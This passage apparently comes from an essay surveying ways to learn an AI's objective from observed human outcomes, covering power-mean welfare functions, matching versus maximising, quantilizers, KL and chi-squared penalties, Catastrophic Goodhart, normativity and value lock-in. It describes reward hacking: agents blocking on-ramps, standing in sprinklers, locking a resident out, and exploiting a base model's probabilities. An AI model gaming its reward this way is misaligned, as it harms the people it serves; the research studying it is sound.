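The studies discussed so far infer weights from a single tax system or a set of proposals. In *Learning Social Welfare Functions*, Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues (2024) ask whether an algorithm can learn a policymaker's rule from many past decisions. Their example is US health officials' decisions during the Covid-19 pandemic, such as closing schools, which helped medically vulnerable people but was hard on students and parents. Assuming the officials were trying to serve the public interest, the aim is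 to infer how they combined these gains and losses.

The algorithm receives the utility of each option for each person. It assumes that the policymaker combines them into a *power mean*,

M = (w₁u₁^p + … + w_d u_d^p)^(1/p),

where u₁ to u_d are the utilities of the d people and w₁ to w_d are their weights, which are never negative and add up to one. The number p determines how the rule treats inequality. If p is 1, M is the weighted average. As p approaches 0, M becomes a weighted product of the utilities. As p goes to minus infinity, only the worst-off person counts.

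Suppose two people have equal weights. One option gives them utilities of 4 and 1, and the other gives them 2 and 2. At p = 0 the options are tied, because √(4 × 1) = √(2 × 2) = 2. The first option is better if p is higher, and the second is better if p is lower. A single choice therefore shows whether the policymaker's p is above or below zero, and choices between other pairs of options can narrow it down further.

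Pardeshi and colleagues prove how many comparisons are enough for the learned rule to predict new choices almost as well as the best rule of this form. The number grows only with the logarithm of d if the weights are known, and with d log d if the algorithm also has to learn them. If a quarter of the recorded choices are wrong at random, the number is four times as large as it would be without errors.

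The guarantees have limited practical use. For 18 people, the bound requires about 4 million comparisons if the weights are known, and about 300 million if they are unknown, to get within 10 percentage points of the best rule's accuracy with 95% confidence. These are worst-case figures, but no government makes millions of comparable decisions. Pardeshi and colleagues also say their algorithm could require too much computation to run for a whole country.

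Pardeshi and colleagues tested their algorithm with data from a US charity that transports donated food. Earlier researchers had estimated how 18 people, including donors, volunteers and staff, valued each of the hundreds of organisations that might receive a donation. Instead of using the charity's own decisions, Pardeshi and colleagues generated decisions from a chosen value of p and random weights, then added noise. With more data and less noise, the learned weights were closer to the true ones, and the learned rule predicted choices better. The estimates of p were less reliable when the algorithm was given only comparisons and the true p was negative, because changes in p then have less effect on the choices. So it may be hard to tell how strongly a policymaker favours the worst-off.

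These tests show that the algorithm can recover a rule of the right form when one exists, but not that any charity or government follows such a rule. The method also requires everyone's utilities as input, which were missing in the case of the two workshops.

Pardeshi and colleagues intend the learned rule to help people understand a policymaker's priorities and ideas of fairness, and to imitate a successful policymaker in new situations. They acknowledge that imitation raises ethical questions if the assumed form is wrong, but argue that power means reduce this risk because they follow from reasonable axioms. This is only partly reassuring, because a power mean can still favor inequality. In one of their tests p was 2.72, and with equal weights such a rule ranks utilities of 3 and 1 above 2 and 2, even though the total is the same.

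Using power means can also hide negative weights, because power means can't have them. If the French government's choices implied negative weights for the rich, the algorithm would return the best-fitting rule without them. That rule would look more reasonable than the choices it came from, and an analyst might never notice that the choices implied negative weights.

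## Copying present outcomes or maximising a learned reward

A matching AI and a maximising AI can do opposite things even when they start from the same records and the same estimated reward, because their formulas differ by one term.

### The entropy term

Let μ be the observed long-run share of each state, and ρ the shares that the AI brings about. Matching means making the KL divergence of ρ from μ,

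Σ ρ(s) log [ρ(s) / μ(s)],

as small as possible. Reversing the sign and splitting the logarithm shows that a matching AI maximises

Σ ρ(s) log μ(s) − Σ ρ(s) log ρ(s).

The first sum is the average log-frequency reward, and the rest is the entropy of the AI's own distribution. An AI that maximises the log-frequency reward has the same objective without the entropy term. *Efficient Exploration via State Marginal Matching* (2019) uses this formula to make agents explore, and warns that an agent without the entropy term converges to the most common state instead of matching the distribution.

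In the dusty room example, the room is currently clean on 40% of days. If an AI takes over the cleaning with a robot that works without any effort from the resident, it can produce any share of clean days. The last column uses the reward estimated from the resident's actions and effort, in which a clean day is worth 1.60 more than a dusty one.

| Clean days | Log-frequency reward | Entropy | Sum of the two | Effort-corrected reward |
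|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −0.51 | 0 | −0.51 | 0 |
| 40% | −0.67 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.64 |
| 100% | −0.92 | 0 | −0.92 | 1.60 |

The AI that maximises log frequency never cleans. The matching AI maximises the sum, so it keeps the room clean on 40% of days. The AI that maximises the effort-corrected reward cleans every day, because cleaning takes the robot none of the effort that deterred the resident.

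Matching still helps the resident a little. If the resident's lapses are mistakes, the present arrangement is worth −0.14 a day, so handing over the chore gains 0.78 even though the room is as dusty as before. But if the AI also had to match how often the resident cleans, the resident would have to keep cleaning on 22% of days and would gain nothing.

The weight on entropy can also be reduced without removing it. With half the weight, the AI would keep the room clean on 31% of days, and with a tenth, on 1.7%. Researchers who train language models call this effect mode collapse, in which a model gives nearly the same answer every time. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces it to the objective of maximising average reward, rather than to poor training. *TMPO* (2026) explains that average reward equals minus the divergence, minus the entropy,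 plus a constant, so maximising reward alone favours less variety.

### The case for matching

The town has survived with its present outcomes for thirty years. There is no such evidence for an outcome that has never occurred, and most large changes to a working town would make it worse, just as most random changes to a working engine would.

Maximising also tends to damage whatever the reward leaves out. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) cites a result by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell that, when resources are limited, maximising a function of only some of the things people care about can make the outcome arbitrarily bad, judged by all of them. A reward learned from the town's records leaves out whatever nobody recorded. A matching AI might neglect those things too, but it has no reason to push the recorded ones to extremes at their expense.

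Errors in the data also do less harm to an AI that matches observed frequencies than to one that maximises a learned reward. If a room is clean on 49% of days but a year of records puts the figure at 51%, a matching AI is wrong by two percentage points, while the error makes an AI that maximises log frequency switch from never cleaning to always cleaning. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) explains the general mechanism by splitting a learned reward into a true part and a spurious part. Optimisation moves a system towards outputs with a high total, including those where only the spurious part is high. The paper gives an example in which training lowers the rate of acceptable outputs even though the reward looked predictive beforehand.

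*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021) gives a formal guarantee for a method close to matching. Its imitator deliberately underestimates the probability of each action and uses the remaining probability to ask the demonstrator what to do. If an event would have been unlikely with the demonstrator in charge, the paper proves an upper limit on its probability with the imitator in charge. The requests for help quickly become rare. But this imitator copies actions, whereas an AI that matches outcomes can choose its own means, so an accident that hardly ever happens when people clean a room may be common when a robot does.

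### The limit at human performance

Shah points out that an AI needs a model of people's mistakes to do better than they do. This applies most strictly to a matching AI, because the mistakes are part of its target. If residents take antibiotics for a third of their colds, which does them no good, the AI has to make sure they keep doing so. It can reproduce the town's outcomes with fewer resources, but it can't improve them.

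A model trained by imitation can sometimes outperform the people it learns from. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained a model only to predict moves in recorded chess games, and it sometimes played better than every player in the data. It did this through low-temperature sampling, which makes a model choose its most probable moves more often than they appear in the data. For example, players might each find the best move in a position 40% of the time and play each of six inferior moves 10% of the time. A model that matched those frequencies would also play the best move 40% of the time, but one that always chose the most common move would play it every time.

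But lowering the temperature amounts to dropping the entropy term one move at a time, so the improvement comes from departing from matching. It also works only if the best option is the most common. In the dusty room example, the resident usually leaves the room alone, whether it is clean or dusty, so a low-temperature copy would never clean. Chess players make different mistakes in the same position, so the best move can still be the most common, but residents who skip the dentist tend to make the same mistake for the same reason, and a low-temperature copy could repeat it.

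### Rare disasters and hidden causes

Matching present outcomes exactly reproduces disasters at their usual rate. If the river floods the town centre on one day in 10,000, an AI that could prevent the flood would still have to let it happen about once every 27 years.

How strongly the objective requires this depends on the direction of the divergence. With the formula above, an AI that prevents every flood and changes nothing else has a divergence of −log 0.9999, or about 0.0001, which is negligible. With the roles of μ and ρ reversed, the divergence is infinite, because the records contain a state that the AI never visits. *f-IRL* allows either direction. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) recommends an approximation of the reversed form for language models, because it makes them cover the full range of good answers. In a town, the same property would penalise an AI for preventing every flood.

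The usual rate is also hard to estimate. Thirty years of daily records would have about a one-in-three chance of containing no flood and about a 30% chance of containing two or more. In either case, the AI would treat a chance result as its target.

An AI can match how often an outcome occurs while changing its cause. The footbridge is broken one month in four because floods and wear outpace repairs. An AI with better tools could keep it sound, so to match that figure it would have to stop repairing the bridge on purpose, or break it. The statistics would be the same, but the residents would have a new grievance because the AI had chosen to leave the bridge broken. The AI could also change who is harmed. If it sees only how many residents are ill at any moment, it could match that number by letting residents take turns being ill or by keeping the same people ill for life. Records for each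 resident would distinguish these cases, but the target for each resident would then be based on very few events.

### Quantilizers

Pure copying and pure maximising both have serious drawbacks, so several researchers have proposed designs that let an AI pursue a goal but limit how far it can depart from ordinary behaviour. The simplest is Jessica Taylor's *quantilizer*. It takes a base distribution of actions, such as those people might take, ranks the actions by expected utility, and picks at random from the top fraction q.

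An AI might have to choose the town's budget from 1,000 plans that residents were equally likely to propose. One plan scores highest on the AI's reward but would ruin the water supply, doing 1,000 units of harm that the reward doesn't count. Choosing a plan at random does 1 unit of harm on average, while a maximiser always picks the ruinous plan and does 1,000. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 picks at random from the 100 highest-scoring plans, so it chooses the ruinous one 1% of the time and does 10 units of harm on average.

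The limit holds in general because a quantilizer takes no action more than 1/q times as often as the base distribution does, so its expected cost is at most 1/q times the base distribution's. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a summary from the research institute where Taylor worked, adds that quantilizing is the best strategy among those that keep costs this low. It also answers an old objection to unambitious AI, that such an AI might build an ambitious one to do its work. A quantilizer will rarely do this if people would hardly ever do it.

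The same cap can apply to the long-run share of time spent in each state. With q = 0.5, no state may become more than twice as common as it is now. If a room is now clean on 40% of days, an AI whose learned reward favours a clean room could keep it clean on up to 80% of days.

Taylor's guarantee assumes that the AI's reward can overlook costs but not benefits. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, worked out what happens without this assumption. If the reward may underestimate how good an action is but can overestimate it only by a limited amount, either copying people or maximising has the best guarantee. If errors in both directions can be arbitrarily large, only copying has any guarantee. Even under Taylor's assumption, quantilizing doesn't always improve the guarantee. In the budget example, copying guarantees the average score minus 1,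 and quantilizing guarantees the average score of the best tenth of plans minus 10, so quantilizing has the better guarantee only if the best tenth score on average more than 9 units above the overall average.

The choice also depends on how much harm ordinary behaviour does. The LessWrong post *when to use quantilization* argues that people may forget to mention some failures when they specify a goal, but should not leave out the mistakes they often make themselves.

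Carey tested the method on three games, using recorded human play and a misleading reward in each. In Mountain Car, the reward was for being far to the right, so an agent that maximised it stayed on the right-hand hill instead of driving to the finish. Maximisers exploited the faulty reward in all three games, and quantilizers outperformed them. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 also clearly beat plain imitation in Hopper, where a one-legged robot has to move forwards, but quantilizers did slightly worse than imitation in Mountain Car and in Video Pinball, the only game in which Taylor's guarantee applied.

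Quantilizing also gives weaker protection when choices are repeated. An AI that quantilizes separately each month with q = 0.5 can make a bad sequence of twelve decisions 2¹², or 4,096, times more likely than it is under the base distribution. Choosing a whole year's plan at once keeps the factor at 2, but requires a base distribution over year-long plans. According to a comment on Forethought's newsletter, how to train a quantilizer is still an open problem.

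### Penalties on leaving the present distribution

Developers of language models usually use a softer limit. They subtract a penalty from the reward, equal to λ times the KL divergence between the new policy and the original one. Korbak and Perez (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, showed that this turns maximising back into a kind of matching, with a new target. Applied to the long-run shares, the target is

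ρ(s) ∝ μ(s) exp(r(s)/λ).

In the dusty room with λ = 1 and the effort-corrected reward, the AI would keep the room clean on 77% of days.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, ask when such a penalty guarantees an improvement. They start from a base policy and call a reward a reasonable proxy if it correlates with the true reward across the states and actions that the base policy produces. *Reward hacking* then means that an AI trained on the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy did. If r is the correlation, and the AI avoids everything that never occurs under the base policy, they prove that

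true gain ≥ (1/r) [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) χ²)].

Both gains are measured in standard deviations under the base policy. The chi-squared divergence χ² is Σ ρ²/μ − 1, summed over state-action pairs (or over states, if the rewards ignore actions). The proof splits the proxy into a part proportional to the true reward and an uncorrelated error. The error can raise the AI's average score by at most √χ² times the error's standard deviation.

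Suppose the proxy is cleanliness, which has a correlation of 0.6 with what the resident wants. An AI that makes every day clean, with clean days otherwise like those in the records, has a proxy gain of 1.22 and a χ² of 1.5. The formula guarantees a true gain of at least 0.41. If the AI instead keeps the room clean by locking the resident out, which at present happens on 1% of days, the proxy gain is still 1.22, but χ² is 99 and the lower bound falls to −11.2. With the penalty recommended in the theorem, ordinary cleaning scores 0.24 and locking the resident out scores −6.7, so the AI chooses ordinary cleaning. A KL penalty also distinguishes the two plans, but more weakly, with a divergence of 4.6 for locking the resident out and 0.9 for ordinary cleaning.

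Laidlaw and colleagues also argue for comparing policies by their states as well as their actions, since small changes in action can add up. In their simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step acts much like the base policy, but the patient's glucose moves far outside the healthy range. They prove that almost every penalty based only on actions fails to guarantee a gain in true reward.

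They tested the penalties in five environments:

- **Traffic.** The proxy is average speed, and the true reward is short commutes. Without a penalty, self-driving cars block the on-ramps so that the motorway flows freely.
- **Pandemic.** The proxy leaves out the political cost of lockdowns.
- **Glucose.** The proxy gives priority to saving money on insulin.
- **Chatbot.** A small reward model stands in for a larger one.
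- **Tomatoes.** A robot waters plants, but the proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler, where every plant looks watered.

The table gives the median true reward, using the best penalty weight for each method. Higher is better, and traffic and glucose scores are in thousands.

| Environment | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on state-action shares | Trained on true reward |
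|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

(For a chatbot that gives a single reply, penalising actions and penalising state-action shares amount to the same thing.)

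The penalty on state-action shares prevented reward hacking in every test. In the traffic and glucose tests, it also achieved about 85% of the improvement that came from training on the true reward. In the pandemic test it achieved only 11%, so staying close to present behaviour can still mean giving up most of the possible improvement.

In the long-run proposal, the base policy is whatever people do now. The correlation that the theorem requires is harder to get. In the dusty room, the log-frequency reward has a correlation of −1 with the true value of a clean day, so the theorem doesn't apply, and a penalty would only slow the AI's progress towards permanent dust. Laidlaw and colleagues also picked the best penalty weights by looking at the true reward, which nobody could do in the town.

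Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, address this uncertainty by training an AI against the worst true reward that has the assumed correlation with the proxy. Their bound is also tighter, guaranteeing a gain of 0.73 instead of 0.41 for the AI that cleans normally. In the same five environments, their policies did better than the earlier method in the worst case and remained competitive on the actual true reward. They also found that policies trained with the earlier method still visited some states that the base policy never reached, because the network that estimates the divergence had too little training to detect them. More training reduced the problem. But in the pandemic and glucose environments, the network flagged no such states for any policy, and Liu and colleagues suspect that it may have missed them.

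### Heavy-tailed errors

A KL penalty can fail completely if the learned reward is occasionally wrong by a huge amount. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models the learned reward as the true utility plus an error. The error is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of an error above a given size falls more slowly than any exponential as the size grows. In that case, some policies earn an arbitrarily high learned reward with almost no divergence from the base policy, but achieve no more true utility than the base policy does.

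To see how, let the error exceed t with probability 1/t³ under present behaviour, for any t above 1. An AI can raise its average reward by at least 10 if it makes errors above t happen with probability 10/t:

| Size of error, t | Probability under the AI | KL divergence | √χ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.15 | 316 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0024 | 3,162 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0003 | 10,000 |

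The more extreme the error in the learned reward, the less KL divergence the AI needs to exploit it. The chi-squared penalty instead rises as the error grows, which is a strong reason to prefer it. Kwa and colleagues note that the weakness comes from KL divergence itself, so comparing states instead of actions doesn't remove it.

This also matters for matching. If t measures harm instead of reward, the second row describes an AI that matches the town's present outcomes to within a KL divergence of 0.0024 but has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing at least 100,000 units of harm. A small KL divergence is therefore weak evidence of safety when losses can be very large, as in epidemics or wars.

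The theorem shows that such policies exist, but it doesn't show that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues prove that when errors are light-tailed and independent of true utility, loosening the penalty can raise true utility without limit. They tested two open reward models and found mostly light tails. They also searched for extreme cases. Even with the best text they found, using it 1% of the time would produce a divergence of about 13 and raise the reward by only about 0.02. A designer can also avoid the problem by capping the reward.

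In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) study the Rényi divergences, a family of penalties that connects most of the methods above. At order 1, the penalty is the KL divergence. At order 2, it is log(1 + χ²). As the order goes to infinity, it becomes the logarithm of the largest ratio ρ/μ, which a quantilizer limits. They prove that, for every order above 1, a fixed limit on the divergence also limits how far the learned reward can rise. The proof covers many heavy tails, but not ones as heavy as 1/t³.

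They then trained a small language model on a reward made heavy-tailed by raising its scores to the sixth, eighth or tenth power. With a KL penalty, a stronger reward model's rating of the answers rose and then collapsed. With penalties of order 2 to 10, it typically rose and levelled off. Zhang and colleagues don't claim that ordinary reward models have tails like these, so the experiment may describe a rare case. The theory of KL penalties is still incomplete for heavy tails. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026) proves guarantees for imperfect models with light-tailed noise and leaves heavy tails to future work.

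### When the reference is itself a model

All these limits assume that the AI knows the present distribution. In practice it would have only a model of the distribution, learned from records, and Cohen and colleagues show that this can undo the protection. If people never do something but the model gives it a probability of 1%, an AI that does it 1% of the time matches the model exactly, even though its divergence from the people is infinite.

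The problem is worst in new situations. A careful model assigns some probability to people behaving in a simple new way after an unprecedented event, such as the river freezing for the first time. They might, for example, follow the rule "from now on, do whatever maximises the AI's reward". If that rule takes 20 more bits to describe than the ordinary one, a model that weights explanations by their simplicity gives it about a millionth of the ordinary rule's weight. If the AI followed the rule after the freeze, its total divergence would be at most about 20 bits for the rest of its life, or 0.002 bits a day over thirty years of daily decisions. More data hardly helps, because simple, unprecedented events keep happening.

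This argument concerns an idealised predictor and an AI clever enough to exploit it. Cohen and colleagues also fine-tuned a language model with a KL penalty towards Mixtral, an open model from 2023, and found that the fine-tuned model exploited the fact that the base model seldom rules out simple behaviour. They describe the result as bad but not catastrophic.

Cohen and colleagues propose using a different reference: an imitator that asks for help when it is uncertain, like the one in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*. An AI limited in this way would have to ask the residents what to do when the river froze. The exact version of that imitator takes too much computation to run, and they had no way to test the idea in practice when they proposed it.

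## Existing harms, changing values and an AI that alters its own evidence

Some things are common even though most people would rather they didn't happen. *Position* (Kazeev and Phan, 2026) cites UNICEF estimates that about 80% of the world's children aged 2 to 14 experience violent discipline in a given month, while only about 30% of adults believe that a proper upbringing requires physical punishment. The figures are not quite comparable, because violent discipline includes verbal abuse. The log-frequency estimate would give a month with violent discipline a reward log 4 (about 1.39) higher than a month without it, because such months are about four times as common.

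Cases like this suggest a moral argument against the whole proposal:

1. Present outcomes include harms that most people reject.
2. An estimate that treats outcomes as chosen counts those harms as things people want, or at least tolerate.
3. An AI that serves the estimate will therefore protect the harms.

Whether an estimate makes this mistake depends on what else the observer knows. An observer who knew how much effort actions take and how the environment changes could explain a dusty room without assuming that anyone likes dust. The same knowledge might also explain other bad outcomes that nobody likes.

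### Carbon dioxide, road deaths and slavery

Human activity has raised the amount of carbon dioxide in the air by about half since industrialisation began. Rohin Shah, who credits the point to Daniel Filan, warns that RLSP might infer that people don't care what the atmosphere is made of, or even that they want more carbon dioxide in it.

An observer who knows the dynamics can rule out that people want carbon dioxide for its own sake, since they burn fuel for heat and transport, and many switch when a cleaner source becomes cheaper. It is much harder to rule out that people are indifferent to emissions. Suppose a person emits 3 tonnes a year, and each tonne does $100 of harm, spread evenly over 8 billion people. The person's own share of the year's harm is about four millionths of a cent, so they have no selfish reason to pay one cent more for clean fuel, however much they dread a hotter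 climate. Like the two workshops on the stream, they can't show by their own choices how much other people's emissions bother them. Support for a carbon tax would be better evidence, because a tax also changes what everyone else does.

Shah explains that RLSP fails to infer that people want oxygen, because evolution adapted people to the air that was already there. The log-frequency estimate does better on this case, if only because it assigns a low reward to every atmosphere that has never occurred.

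Knowing the risks and prices people face helps more with road deaths. Suppose the town has a fatal crash in one month out of ten. The log-frequency estimate puts a month without a crash log 9, or 2.20 units, above a month with one. The ranking is right, but the gap is absurdly small, the same as the gap between the car and the train for a resident who drove 90% of the time. An observer who knows the risks can see that drivers choose trips, each with a tiny chance of death. If someone pays €500 for a safety feature that lowers their lifetime risk of dying in a crash by 1 in 5,000, they value avoiding that death at €2.5 million or more. An AI with this estimate would understand why people accept some danger, and would remove the danger once safer cars became cheap. It might still undervalue pedestrians' lives, which the driver's purchase doesn't measure.

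Slavery in the United States is the hardest of these cases. In 1860, about a third of the people in the slave states were enslaved. Plantation records would show the same people doing the same work year after year, and an observer who ignored coercion might conclude that they wanted to do it. An observer who knew about the whippings and patrols would conclude the opposite, because people who ran away despite those risks must have wanted freedom very badly.

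But the estimate of the *society's* objective stays the same. Slaveholders controlled the land, the courts and the legislatures, so an objective that fits the outcome gives enslaved people almost no weight, much as market-based weights favour the rich. Better data would only confirm those weights. An AI that served this objective would have helped to catch fugitives. The moral argument therefore still applies when the observer is right about what everyone wants, and this is its most serious form.

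### The case for inherited practice

An AI that overrode every practice people couldn't justify would also do damage. Suppose the residents have never built on the meadow by the river because great floods reach it, but nobody remembers that reason. An AI that relied on stated reasons might build there, and the next great flood would damage the buildings.

Language involves a lot of knowledge of this kind. *Learning Normativity* points out that native speakers follow rules of grammar that they can't state, and that children are usually fluent before anyone teaches them the rules. Linguists are still trying to work out these rules.

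Old customs may also contain useful knowledge. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes culture as a process of selection. Crafts, money and ways of settling disputes spread partly because they helped the communities that had them. Practices that badly damaged a community tended to disappear when it lost out to others. The paper calls this protection imperfect. One reason is that selection between communities can preserve a practice, such as slavery, that ruins some members' lives while the community as a whole prospers. Selection also takes time, and thirty years of records may not include a single great flood. How old a practice is and whom it harms are therefore better guides to its value than how common it is.

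Shah proposes that an AI use the preferences it infers from the state of the world to learn what *not* to do, which people rarely think to mention. The aim is to prevent some bad outcomes without treating those preferences as a utility function to maximise. An AI used this way would leave the meadow alone until someone asked it to build there. AI systems that understood how to behave normally in human society could speed up technology and improve decisions. If people later wanted an AI that pursued their values without supervision, they could solve that harder problem then.

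Even this modest aim requires knowledge of causes. Shah notes that most cliffs have no warning signs, so an AI that preserved whatever was common might stop people from putting signs up. He also concedes that RLSP solves none of the theoretical problems with AI that follows norms. When a reader suggested recording many people for months or years and applying IRL to the recordings, he guessed that this would work better than RLSP because it would have far more data, but he expected both to go badly.

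### What people do and what they count as correct

In *Learning Normativity*, Abram Demski distinguishes what people do from what they consider correct. People make typing errors, but they can usually recognise and fix them. Common usage is therefore good evidence of correct usage, but not identical to it. A system that learned the norm could write better than the people it learned from, and they would be able to recognise the improvement.

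This distinction helps with some of the harms above. When residents skip the dentist and later say they should have gone, that statement is evidence about the norm, but it doesn't appear in the record of visits. The same is true when parents say they regret hitting a child.

Demski doesn't treat people's corrections as final either, because teachers make mistakes, rules have exceptions and dictionaries contain misprints. He wants a learner that can revise its trust in any source, for example by noticing that someone's feedback gets worse just before lunch. But that leaves no fixed measure of error to train the system on. Learning how to interpret feedback doesn't solve this problem, because someone then has to specify what counts as interpreting it well.

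Spelling is also an unusually favourable example. Nearly everyone who notices a typo agrees that it is one, whereas people who disagree about smacking children usually still disagree after thinking about it again. And if enough people keep making a mistake in their language, it eventually becomes correct, but few would accept that cruelty becomes right if enough people keep doing it.

### Behaviour, axioms and aspirations

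Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues (2025), in *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment*, call alignment *empirical* when its target is observed human behaviour and *prescriptive* when its target comes from axioms stated in advance. They oppose building an empirical target into an AI before deployment, which is what the long-run proposal does, but they accept using observations to correct a system after deployment.

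They argue that more data reduces only the error from random sampling. Suppose 80% of the town's residents appear in the health records and see a doctor in 60% of years, while the other 20% never appear and see one in only 20% of years. The true average for the whole town is 52%, but the estimate will stay at 60% however long the records run. Hidden causes and badly chosen variables also produce errors that don't shrink with more data.

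They also argue that people are better at stating rational principles than at following them. Most people agree that someone who prefers the clinic to the library, and the library to the bridge, should prefer the clinic to the bridge. In experiments, people often break this rule, especially when there are many options. Rodemann and colleagues describe a remedy in which people compare one pair of options at a time. If the order of a pair can be inferred from earlier answers, people are never asked about it, so the resulting ranking can't break the rule.

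One experiment resembles the choice between matching the human distribution and meeting a stated standard. Researchers used two methods of choosing the next word to generate text from the same language model, GPT-2 XL. They scored the text for its statistical similarity to human writing and, separately, for a combination of coherence and variety. Then they asked people which text was better.

| | Contrastive search | DoubleExp |
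|---|---|---|
| Similarity to human text | 82.8 | 87.2 |
| Coherence and variety | 89.7 | 82.2 |
| Judges who found it more coherent | 66% | 34% |
| Judges who found it more fluent | 59% | 41% |

People preferred the text that was less like human writing, which mainly supports asking people what they prefer over copying them. The result is useful evidence against matching, although it comes from one old model and two methods. It is weaker evidence for axioms, because the judges' choices are themselves observed behaviour.

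Axioms also leave most moral questions open, since even a slaveholder's preferences could be consistent. Rodemann and colleagues mention AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game go without human examples and surpassed a version trained on human play. But the rules of go define winning, and no comparable rule defines success for a town. The researchers also acknowledge a practical case for the empirical approach, since training on human feedback has produced smaller, cheaper models that perform well for a particular group of users.

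Kazeev and Phan want AI to serve people's aspirations instead of their behaviour. They propose a floor that no local preference can override. The AI's objective is competence, meaning that it actually solves the user's problem, and it must stay accurate, honest and lawful while doing so. Above the floor, it can adapt to local customs and to legitimate disagreements, such as whether to prioritise growth or conservation.

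Kazeev and Phan worry about behaviour such as bribery and the use of personal connections, which they regard as a rational response to bad institutions. In one survey, 54% of people in Lebanon had used personal connections to get public services. In the EU, 68% agree that bribery and connections are often the easiest way to obtain certain public services. An AI that learned its reward function from this behaviour would help people arrange favours, which would strengthen the institutions that make favours necessary.

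Kazeev and Phan answer the objection that a fixed floor of aspirations is undemocratic by arguing that majorities have often backed discrimination and that a fair procedure doesn't guarantee a good norm. They want developers to publish the floor and let affected communities challenge it. They answer the objection that the list is Western by arguing that each item has a test outside public opinion. For example, accuracy depends on facts, and competence on results. They grant that relying on such tests is itself a choice rooted in a tradition.

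More seriously, the floor doesn't clearly exclude the harms that motivate it. Physical punishment at home is legal in over 130 jurisdictions, by Kazeev and Phan's own figures, and slavery was legal too. An accurate AI would have to tell parents about the damage that hitting does, which is valuable, but the four requirements don't forbid it to help them hit their children. Kazeev and Phan keep separate safety limits for requests that are lawful but harmful, and those limits would have to prevent much of the harm. Asking people about their aspirations wouldn't settle the matter either, since majorities across much of the Middle East, North Africa and sub-Saharan Africa openly reject homosexuality in surveys.

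Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, reject preferences as the target and propose that everyone with a stake in a system negotiate and agree on standards that suit its social role. A teaching assistant and a court's research tool would then follow different standards. Kazeev and Phan object that negotiators with bad values may write them into the agreement. Whether that happens depends on whose consent the procedure requires. A vote among slaveholders would have approved slavery, but a rule that required the consent of enslaved people would not have. This is a better answer to the question of who decides, as long as those who bear the harm can take part, which small children can't.

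### A target that preserves old values

Suppose the share of residents who smoke has fallen steadily from 40% to 20% over thirty years. The average over the records is 30%, so an AI that matched it would have to increase the number of smokers by half. An AI that matched only last year's figure would avoid this, but it would keep smoking at 20% when more residents were about to quit.

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model what happens when personal AI assistants keep pulling people towards their past values. Let V be a person's values, M the assistant's model of those values, and E the values that would serve the person best in present circumstances. In the simplest version,

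dV/dt = α(M − V) + w(E − V)

dM/dt = λ(V − M).

People learn from experience at rate w, the assistant pulls them towards its model with strength α, and it updates the model at rate λ. If circumstances change at a steady speed, people end up behind them by

(α + λ) / (λw)

time steps. With the paper's default values (α and λ both 0.1, w 0.05), the lag is 40 steps, compared with 20 without an assistant. If the assistant never updates its model, the lag grows without limit, because people's values then change only a third as fast as their circumstances.

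People may not notice that they and the assistant are both falling behind events, because the assistant's picture of them is only 10 steps out of date and so seems to fit them well. In the model, people use an assistant less when it fits their values badly, but at the default speed of change they still use it 99.8% of the time.

Tomašev and colleagues also simulated sudden changes in a population of 1,000 people with assistants. Recovery took much longer when the assistants' pull was stronger. In the equations, 0.2% of the original gap between people's values and their circumstances remains after 120 steps without an assistant, compared with 6% when α is 0.1 and 37% when α is 0.5. The paper calls this *value lock-in*, though in these equations people eventually catch up with a single change as long as the assistant keeps updating.

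The delay gets worse if laws and institutions follow people's values, an effect the paper calls "double stagnation". If institutions respond to people as quickly as people learn from experience, then without assistants, circumstances change at half the speed that outside forces alone would produce. With assistants, they change at a third of the speed from outside forces alone if α is 0.1, and a seventh if it is 0.5.

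The proposed remedy is for an assistant to influence a person less and update its model faster whenever the person's values don't fit their circumstances. If the assistant only reduces its influence, its model stays out of date, and the assistant later draws the person back toward their old values. But to know when to adjust, the assistant needs a measure of which values suit present circumstances, and that is at least as hard to find as the original target.

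The model also treats every change in circumstances as one people should adapt to. If a society began to take away people's rights, the model would count attachment to the old values as a failure to adapt, even though that attachment might be the best protection available. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that the model can't distinguish harmful change from good change.

All these results come from equations and simulations. The paper also cites experiments with people, which show that AI can change opinions. In one, short conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. In another, GPT-4 was more persuasive than humans 64.4% of the time when given basic information about the other person. Neither experiment tested whether an AI can keep people's values from changing.

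### A target that follows the AI's own influence

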